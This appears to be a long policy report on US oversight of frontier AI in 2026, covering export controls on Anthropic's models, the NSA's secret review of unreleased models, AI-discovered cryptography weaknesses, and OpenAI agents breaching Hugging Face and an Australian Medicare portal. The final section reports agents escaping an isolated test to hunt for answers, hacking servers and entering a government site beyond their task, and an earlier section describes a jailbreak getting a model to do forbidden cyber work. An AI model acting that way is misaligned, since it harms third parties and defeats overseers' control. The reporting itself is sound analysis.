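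The Commerce Department was an odd choice to act first, because the executive order had given it only a consultative role (Brennan Center, 2026). It also had a testing agreement with Anthropic, which says it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute. One part of the government therefore had a chance to study the model before another part ordered it off the market.

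The dispute was about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Amazon researchers had reportedly found one that made Fable 5 perform forbidden cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so holding every developer to the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

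Anthropic has a good point about the standard. Its evidence about the danger is less decisive, because a trick that turned up minor flaws in a demonstration might also turn up serious ones. Officials had a reason to investigate, but it is much harder to judge whether they had a reason to shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because the letter gave no details of the national security concern. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

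Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was challenging the designation in court. Just Security notes that some observers therefore suspected the government of singling Anthropic out.

Access to the models returned in stages. A second letter on June 26 made an exception for certain trusted partners, and more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos, according to *The Once and Future Fable 5*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

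Lutnick said that exporting either model no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models and keep Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. A foreign bank that wanted Mythos 5 in July would therefore have been blocked by a promise Anthropic made in private talks, not by an export control. The government did not publish the terms in the Federal Register, where it normally announces new rules, so the next company in this position could not look them up.

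### The limits on GPT-5.6

On June 26, the same day as the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. This time the government used no legal power. OpenAI had shown officials the model and its plans, and they had asked for a limited preview. OpenAI agreed and told the government who the partners were.

The request came from the White House, and OpenAI consulted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director about the change, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, which cites Politico. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" for users. On July 8, Axios reported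 that the administration had cleared the model for broad release, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

OpenAI may well have agreed partly out of caution. But it had also just seen Anthropic lose its two best products in one evening, and it could not safely assume that the same would not happen to GPT-5.6. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that day that the voluntary scheme was, in practice, compulsory approval. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system opaque and "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had neither prepared nor hired the experts they needed.

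### What the controls meant abroad

In June, Washington was telling foreign governments that the danger was close. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint statement that AI models capable of large-scale cyberattacks would arrive within months. The alliance said the models would be able to overcome the defences of governments and businesses, and urged leaders in both to act immediately, according to ITnews.

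The other message was that allies could not count on having the best American models to defend themselves. The statement followed the order against Anthropic, and that order made no exception for citizens of the four other members. Even after July 1, a British hospital or an Australian power company could use Fable 5 to look for flaws in its own systems, but not Mythos 5, which was better at finding them.

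France's president, Emmanuel Macron, raised this at the G7 summit in June, at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, he warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. In Britain, RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* described the order as part of a wider shift in which governments treat access to frontier AI as a national security matter and quietly remove it from open political debate.

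Foreign companies now have a practical reason to keep a second supplier, and the obvious candidates are Chinese. Anyone can download the leading Chinese open models and run them on their own machines, where American officials can't switch them off. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, just as Fable 5 disappeared, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16. RANE warned that the American restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign markets. Chinese models also carry legal risks, according to the National Law Review, especially for companies subject to American export rules.

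These models also limit what American controls can achieve. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, holding back an American model gives defenders perhaps six months before anyone can download a similar one. Defenders could repair a lot of software in that time, but only if they can use the better model. The administration's framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

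### The secret framework and the NSA's vetting

The administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that officials still had not published it and were not required to publish the results of their reviews. Altman, whose company had submitted its Astra model after the internal alarm in August, called the review "productive".

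Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large developers had read the unpublished rules, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish them. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to enforce its request for the document.

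On December 6, VandeHei (2026), a co-founder of Axios, reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, beyond the framework, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models and asked companies to pause some research relevant to breaking encryption. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and says it is unclear why officials hide it.

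The article does not name the models or explain what "rejected" meant. An official might have told a company to add safeguards and come back in a month, or never to release the model. A delay would resemble the treatment of GPT-5.6, while a permanent ban would be a much greater use of power than anything the government has admitted. Either would make public releases a worse guide to what American companies can do, because outsiders could no longer tell whether an unreleased model had failed, cost too much to run or alarmed the NSA.

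Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force (VandeHei calls it the Super Intelligence Task Force). Clayton oversees the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the agency's hidden role almost certainly played a part in the choice. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission with no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

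The force also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The Associated Press reported that the group is supposed to consult widely, including with religious organisations and public interest groups.

Clayton's two jobs conflict. Trump told him to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", but he also oversees the agency that slows American models down. A single official can weigh these aims quickly, which is useful in a crisis, but outsiders cannot see how he does it. CAISI is also becoming less independent of the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office there. Some people welcome this because it might bring CAISI more attention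 and money.

### The case for and against quiet control

Speed is the best argument for handling new models this way. If a company finds that its new model can break into most government networks, officials need something they can do within days. The framework was finished almost four months after Anthropic's announcement in April, and Congress would probably have needed longer. The letter of June 12 took effect in hours, and OpenAI changed its launch on request.

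VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the people and technical ability to test the top models by attacking them and to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis, and he considers its involvement smart and proactive. Secrecy also has some value, because developers could train a model to do well on a published test, and foreign services could use a published list of the abilities that worry the NSA to decide what to steal.

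Even critics accept much of this. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) grants that security review before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

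The NSA's skill is a reason to let it test models, but a much weaker reason to let it help decide in secret which ones the public may use, because the agency has its own interests. Part of its job is to break into foreign computers, so a model that finds thousands of unknown flaws is valuable to it as long as others don't have the model and haven't fixed the flaws.

The legal objection is that Congress never created a licensing system for AI models, and the June order's scheme explicitly does not authorise one. If officials can still reject a model, they must be relying on the company's consent or on the threat of harsher action. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the export controls on Anthropic now serve as that threat. Informal requests are also harder to contest than the letter was, because a company that gives in to one has no formal order to challenge in court.

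Conner (2026) returned to the subject in October in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute depends on American developers for early access. If the framework did forbid sharing, Britain could lose its best source of warning without knowing why.

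Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or clears a company in which the president's family has invested while blocking its competitor. There is no evidence that either has happened. Officials imposed limits on OpenAI two weeks after the order against Anthropic, which suggests their concern went beyond one company they disliked, although they treated OpenAI much more gently.

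De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds and keeping the test methods secret. For decades, American export rules for encryption stated the key lengths that triggered controls, so a company could work out its obligations without learning how the government assessed the risk. Rules for AI might similarly name particular hacking abilities that trigger a review. These thresholds would be harder to set well than those for encryption, because anyone can count the bits in a key, while testers disagree about what a model can do. They would still be a clear improvement on rules that a small company cannot read.

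The Atlantic Council wants Congress to go further. Under its proposal, CAISI would review models, and the Commerce Department could restrict one only after a written finding from CAISI. The government could suspend a widely used model in an emergency only with a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, which it would have to send to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence.

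The time limit would have changed nothing in June, when the controls lasted less than three weeks. The requirement of ongoing harm would probably have prevented the controls, since nobody had publicly shown that the jailbreak had hurt anyone. That requirement may be right for a chatbot already in general use, but it would be a bad rule for a newly discovered capability, where the aim is to act before the first attack. Requiring a finding of likely and severe harm, with the same deadlines, would fit that case better.

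The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop telling the government about their models if their disclosures can be used to restrict them. This would do more damage than any badly drafted threshold, because officials learn of most breakthroughs from the developers. It does not seem to have happened so far. VandeHei reports that in private talks that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their unexpected progress on the mathematics behind encryption. But a company has less to lose by reporting a line of research than by reporting a problem with a product it plans to launch next week.

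## The encryption warning of December 2026 and the choice of whom to tell

The encryption findings that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reported to the government are the clearest real case so far of an unannounced AI breakthrough. From the summer of 2026 until late November, almost nobody outside the companies and a few agencies knew about them. The secret came out in less than two weeks, through rumours, a set of unrelated papers, two official statements that seemed to contradict each other and finally a confirmation from two of the companies.

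### What the companies found

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic 2026), saying that researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have existed for as long as the systems that depend on it. The companies did not name the affected systems.

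Much of the internet's security depends on two mathematical operations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. RSA, an encryption system from the 1970s, relies on multiplying prime numbers. Anyone can multiply 53 by 61 to get 3,233, but finding 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes longer, and no publicly known method is practical for numbers of more than 600 digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography starts from a known point on a curve and adds it to itself a secret number of times. An eavesdropper can see the starting and ending points but has to work out how many additions were made. Someone who could reverse these operations quickly could read private messages, impersonate a bank's website or forge a software update.

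The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve such problems efficiently, as Gongora explains in *Digital security*. Nobody has built one that powerful, but the US standards agency, NIST, has already approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. These use different mathematics, and the joint statement says the new findings do not affect them.

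The weaknesses must therefore be in older systems. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, said AI companies had briefed him. When someone on X asked what was affected, he said to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves, according to Gongora. On December 3, Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. These are only clues, since Prince may have named both systems to avoid revealing which was weak, and the browser makers may just have been cautious.

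VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. A hypothetical example shows how a system can be weakened without being broken. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A discovery that cut this to 2<sup>90</sup> would reduce the work by a factor of about 275 billion. The attack would still take more than 10<sup>27</sup> steps, each made up of many ordinary computer operations. A criminal with a few rented machines could not carry it out, but a government or a leading AI company might start to consider what it would cost.

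### The private reports and the pause

The companies' private reports alarmed the NSA, according to VandeHei, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

Accounts differ on whether the companies all paused their research. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), which relays a Reuters report of December 6, says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied. AFP interpreted the joint statement as showing that Anthropic and OpenAI were still running encryption tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI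 find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

The NSA may have asked for limits on the research rather than a complete halt. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to confine such research to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. If that is right, the accounts are mostly consistent, because a company could halt its general work on code-breaking while a small team kept testing new models.

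### How the secret came out

On November 25, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" AI companies were hiding "bombshells", and predicted that some would break cryptography now in use. Mowshowitz thinks much of the early panic came from people misreading this prediction as a report that the cryptography had already been broken.

The companies' silence about encryption was also a clue. Griffin notes in *The technology that keeps the whole internet safe* that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently published papers on a wide range of unsolved mathematical problems, but very few had any connection with encryption. Georgy Flerov reasoned the same way in 1942 when he inferred an American bomb programme from missing physics papers. AI companies normally reveal too little for a gap to mean much, but in 2026 they had been announcing mathematical results freely.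 Griffin allows that the gap could have been a coincidence.

Officials soon heard the rumours but could neither confirm nor dismiss them. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had to say whether he knew of AI systems that could break encryption. Ben Spencer, the British opposition's spokesman on AI, wrote to a minister to ask how AI might affect the security of government systems.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to publish separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. It had privately shown its findings to several cryptographers in November, as Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. On November 26, *Nature* ran a story speculating about a potentially devastating cryptographic breakthrough.

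Three days later, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's main paper, posted a hash of its title. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, but anyone can hash a guess and see whether the result matches. Hoskinson had not added random characters to the title to prevent this, and by 7:10 the next morning someone had found the title.

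Anthropic published the papers that evening, November 30. According to The Block, The Information reported the same day that OpenAI had paused work on potential cryptography breakthroughs. The pause was unexplained, so it was natural for readers to assume that the published discovery was the reason for it.

### Why the lattice papers were a different matter

The main lattice paper describes a method for quantum computers that would solve some of the mathematical problems behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. This can happen when a method's running time starts much higher than that of earlier methods but grows more slowly as keys get larger.

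In an invented example, an old method takes 2<sup>n/4</sup> steps for a key of size *n* and a new one takes 2<sup>4(log₂ n)²</sup>. At a key size of 1,024, the old method needs 2<sup>256</sup> steps and the new one needs 2<sup>400</sup>, so the new one is far slower. At 4,096, the old method needs 2<sup>1024</sup> steps and the new one needs only 2<sup>576</sup>, so the new one is faster in theory, although neither could be carried out in practice.

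Anthropic said the result still lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more regular and efficient kind that both standards use. Its three other papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, more than 20 cryptographers who had come together that weekend, agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards. They recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography and, where possible, combining schemes that depend on different mathematics.

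The lattice papers raised a distant doubt about the new encryption systems, while the secret findings concerned the old ones. A company that confused the two and delayed its upgrade would have kept the encryption that was actually in danger. Before the papers came out, the cryptocurrency investor Nic Carter expected people to abandon lattice-based systems, although the alternative he had in mind produces much larger and more cumbersome signatures.

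### Why the two statements of December 2 could both be true

On December 2, the NSA said the AI companies' discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a second statement the same day, the NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, and the agencies did not answer its messages, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

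The NSA wrote its warning for the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that these systems handle intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. The joint statement was about the country as a whole. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* summarises it as a call for banks, hospitals, energy companies and others to speed up their upgrades, and says it set no timelines or technical requirements.

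Secrets can also be at risk long before anyone can read them. Intelligence agencies collect encrypted traffic and store it until they can break the encryption, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later" that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes. Information is exposed to this if:

time it must stay secret + time needed to replace the encryption > time until someone can break it

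Suppose a rival will be able to break today's encryption in ten years and an organisation needs four years to replace it. A military plan that must stay secret for 25 years is already exposed, because 4 + 25 is more than 10. A payment card number that matters for three years is safe, because 4 + 3 is less than 10, but it would be exposed too if an AI discovery cut the ten years to six. Nobody could read either today, so both American statements would be correct.

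Replacing the encryption later does not protect messages that a rival has already copied. This is why Philip Reiner, who heads the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that data that adversaries have already stolen is now on "an even tighter clock".

The NSA was also worried about hardware. Many devices check a digital signature before they accept new firmware (their built-in software), and some can never change how they check it. A radio or satellite bought in 2026 with an old signature method might therefore accept forged firmware for decades. Buyers have to address this problem when they order equipment, well before anyone can forge a signature.

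A very expensive attack would also fit both statements. If only a few states or companies could afford to break a single key, ordinary bank customers would have little to fear, but the keys that protect a country's military communications might be worth the cost of breaking. VandeHei's report that the companies could plausibly succeed with enough computing power suggests such an attack, although no official has confirmed it.

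The warning repeated advice from June, when the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* ordered a faster move to post-quantum cryptography and named the risk from stored data. Officials gave only part of the new reason for urgency. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times. Saying so in the statements would have prevented a lot of confusion. On the day the statements came out, Carter could still see two explanations, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026): either a company had found a way for ordinary computers to attack the old systems, or the NSA was worried about lattices.

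### The reaction in industry and the markets

On the day of the warning, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call to upgrade. A cryptographer told Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". Prince wrote that it was "no longer a drill". Other experts urged calm, telling Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but that businesses should still move quickly to the new algorithms.

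A hoax could be hard to dismiss because so few facts were available. On December 4, Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, claimed that a proof of P = BQP existed. If P = BQP, ordinary computers could efficiently solve every yes-or-no problem that quantum computers can, and so could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Mark Chen of OpenAI had to deny the claim publicly.

Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to show who may spend a coin, so anyone who could work out an owner's secret key could take the money. Bitcoin's price fell below $49,000 on December 4 for the first time since February 2024. Two days later it was about $46,600, down more than 20 percent from a week earlier, according to The Block. Some of that fall may have had other causes.

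Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said the cryptography used by its validators, the computers that confirm transactions, was "no longer comfortably safe". He complained that he had to make decisions based on "whisper networks". His complaint is fair, because no one can order a public network to upgrade. Its developers have to persuade thousands of people to do so, and they don't have the evidence, whereas a bank can follow government advice without knowing the reason.

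### Allies with different amounts of information

The NSA and CAISI had known since the summer, but other governments learned of the findings later and in different amounts of detail.

| Audience | When | What they seem to have received |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and CAISI | From the summer | Private reports from the companies |
| Selected cryptographers | November | Drafts of the lattice papers |
| Cloudflare's chief executive | By December 2 | A briefing he could not discuss in detail |
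| British cyber officials | By early December | Enough to call the discovery valid |
| EU governments | December | Incomplete information, according to European officials |
| The public | December 2 and 5 | Confirmation that weaknesses exist, without the systems or methods |

Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to a Financial Times report relayed by HeadTopics. He must have had more information than the public statements contained, though he did not say who had provided it. His confirmation was useful because it came from outside the American government and the companies. Whitehouse also said that people did not need to worry about their bank accounts and that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic, according to an AFP report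 in Bangla Mirror.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security advised companies and public bodies on December 3 to move promptly to quantum-resistant cryptography. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said Europe shared the American concerns and assessment, and pointed to an agreement to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030.

European officials privately complained to Politico that they had had to judge the risks and reassure the public without reliable information, according to Kurir's *Amerikanci drže Evropsku uniju "u mraku"*, a Serbian summary of Politico's article. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, asked whether outsiders would ever see the algorithms. He expected the key information to arrive late, which he called very problematic. If these complaints are accurate, Regnier endorsed an assessment that the Commission had little means of checking.

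European governments had also been left out in April, when Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do. This time Cloudflare, a private American company, may have known more than most of them. It carries a large share of the world's web traffic, so there was a practical reason to tell it early, but that will not make the order of the briefings easier to accept in Berlin or Paris.

### What Chinese commentators made of it

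Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, said that markets were more alarmed than the evidence justified and that nobody had broken a widely used algorithm. Chen Libo, an engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compared the findings to cracks in a wall that would not fall any time soon.

The article's greater concern was access. It argued that if only a few foreign models can find and repair serious flaws, other countries effectively decide when China can defend its systems. Many Chinese companies have only limited access to the leading American models, and asking about security can lead to identity checks or a suspended account. An industry participant called this a new technological chokepoint. The article proposed that China build its own models, tools and standards for finding weaknesses.

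Global Times often reflects official thinking, but one article does not show what Chinese intelligence believed or did. Its argument is still awkward for American officials, who restrict models and findings partly to keep dangerous abilities from China. Chinese commentators cite those restrictions as a reason to develop the abilities at home.

### What each choice gives away

An ordinary software flaw is hard to disclose safely because the repair often shows attackers where the flaw was. The encryption findings were easier to disclose because post-quantum replacements already existed. Officials could tell people what to do without explaining how the attack worked. A future breakthrough may have no ready-made defence, and officials would then have much less useful advice to justify the risk of going public.

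Even a vague warning helps a rival, because it confirms there is something to find. A Chinese laboratory that saw a 1 percent chance that current AI could weaken these systems might have put only two people on the problem. Once the American government and two leading companies confirmed a discovery, the laboratory could justify a large team and a lot of computing power.

Further hints narrow the search. Prince's answer pointed to RSA and elliptic curves, and Google's and Mozilla's announcements drew attention to one curve. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators in its guidance to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Each of these steps was reasonable, and defenders could hardly act without taking some of them. Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, which makes sense because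 a rival could use the dates to estimate how capable a model it would need.

Secrecy also meant that organisations lost several months in which they could have started work with a better idea of the urgency. The government was already promoting the upgrade, but people rarely hurry for a danger they expect in the 2030s. Gongora's colleagues talk to organisations about replacing their encryption, and find that most accept the need but ask whether it could wait a few more years. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027 instead of several years from now, so knowing about the findings changed their priorities.

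Secrecy also made the government lose control over the timing. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. By then, rumours had been spreading for a week. Elliot Glazer, whom Mowshowitz quotes, blamed Anthropic for causing unnecessary panic by keeping its lattice papers secret for weeks when they posed no practical danger. Mowshowitz replies that critics were wrong to conclude from the harmless papers that nothing was going on. Both have a point, since holding back the lattice papers probably did more harm than good, but the hidden findings gave the companies a much better reason for caution.

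Briefing a few allies first lets experts check a claim before millions of people act on it, and in Britain it produced a credible second opinion. But the governments left out know less and still have to defend American advice to their own citizens. Officials in the European exercise about FlowGPT had argued over the same choice, but none of them had to play the country left out. The United States could have reduced the resentment at little risk by giving every ally the same practical instructions a day or two before the announcement and sharing the details of the attack only with the few people who needed to check it.

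### The case for and against a research pause

Pausing research before anyone has worked out an attack would leave spies with no attack to steal. CBS News points out that AI companies have recently been shown to be hackable, and that any new code-breaking algorithms they discover could be stolen. A pause also gives defenders more time. Even a few months would help if that were long enough for Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies to move their most important systems.

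The NSA is reportedly considering longer-lasting rules. According to Reuters, as relayed by The Block, they could require government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limit the ability of commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption, and let the NSA see significant findings first. The agency has shown the proposals to the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, how the government would enforce them or which agency would be responsible.

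*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts secrecy about dangerous results but opposes slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that people trust encryption because experts have spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field. Anthropic and OpenAI, which quoted her in their joint statement, have an interest in avoiding limits on their research.

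Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He said the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not.

The discovery partly supports him, since two rival companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. But they may not have found the same ones, and both had models ahead of anything in public use. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models suggested that leading Chinese open models were about six months behind. If a Chinese company would need a year to make the discovery independently but could steal it in six months, an American pause would gain at most six months, while the EU's deadline for high-risk systems is four years away.

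Soghoian is therefore probably right that a pause cannot keep the knowledge from rivals for as long as the slowest organisations need to replace their encryption. But six months would still have some value, because some of the most important systems could switch in that time.

A better objection is that a broad pause would stop useful research along with dangerous research. The world is moving to post-quantum systems that experts have studied for much less time than RSA. Anthropic's lattice papers describe a possible long-term problem in one kind of lattice and give evidence in favour of another, and defenders need to know this before they install the new systems everywhere. Finding another way to attack RSA helps them much less, because they already know they have to replace it.

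The government could therefore restrict work on practical attacks against the old encryption systems and encourage companies to test the new ones. Officials would still need some research on the old systems to decide which to replace first, and a model that learns to attack encryption based on one kind of mathematics might get better at attacking encryption based on another. But this rule would help defenders more than halting all research in the field.

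Security clearances would make that testing harder. They generally require American citizenship, and many leading cryptographers are not American. The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants AI companies to tell outside experts what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. A company could share little of that if the work were limited to people with clearances.

The first-look rule would help the government prepare before a discovery leaked, but it would worsen the NSA's conflict of interest, since the agency might prefer to use a weakness for a while before warning anyone. Foreign governments know this, so under the rule, each time the NSA warned them about an encryption system, they would have reason to wonder how long it had been reading their messages.

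## AI agents that break into another country's systems

The encryption findings could stay secret for months because they never left the companies' own machines. AI agents with internet access, however, can act on other people's machines. If one breaks into a foreign government's network during a company's test, the victim sees a foreign intrusion, although no government ordered it, and the company may not know it has happened. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in this way in June 2026. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data.

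The Hugging Face case was between two American companies, but it is much better documented than the Australian case, so it is a better guide to how a victim and a developer work out what happened.

### Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21 that they had reached the internet and searched for the test's answers, which they inferred Hugging Face might have. The main break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to 13. Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August.

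Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had told the police but did not know which model the attacker had used. Its staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, because the safeguards on the commercial models they tried first blocked requests containing real attack data.

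On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. As of July 20, Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to files its agents had left in an outside account. The files included Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection that day and told the public the next day.

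OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An internal team saw agents gain forbidden internet access in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, but on-call staff decided the test could continue.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that creators are liable for what they build and would not let OpenAI blame "a bunch of agents", according to Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*. But no American court has ruled on whether the main federal hacking statute covers frontier models, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to give a model a hacking task with its safeguards off and some access to the internet,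 and the June 27 alert would support that argument.

### The Australian government website

In the Australian case, the agent's task was much more innocent. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The break-in happened early on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States.

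Neither side noticed for almost two months. OpenAI found the breach around August 11, while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address where the public can report security flaws. OpenAI said that the model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, but that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

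Services Australia's staff opened the email the next afternoon, checked the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on September 15. They told the Australian Signals Directorate that same day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The directorate is Australia's counterpart to the NSA. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they did.

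Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in New York on September 23. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of "Australia's extreme concern", according to The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*. He objected to the 84-day wait and the use of a public mailbox, and said there would be legal consequences. His deputy, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for weeks by then.

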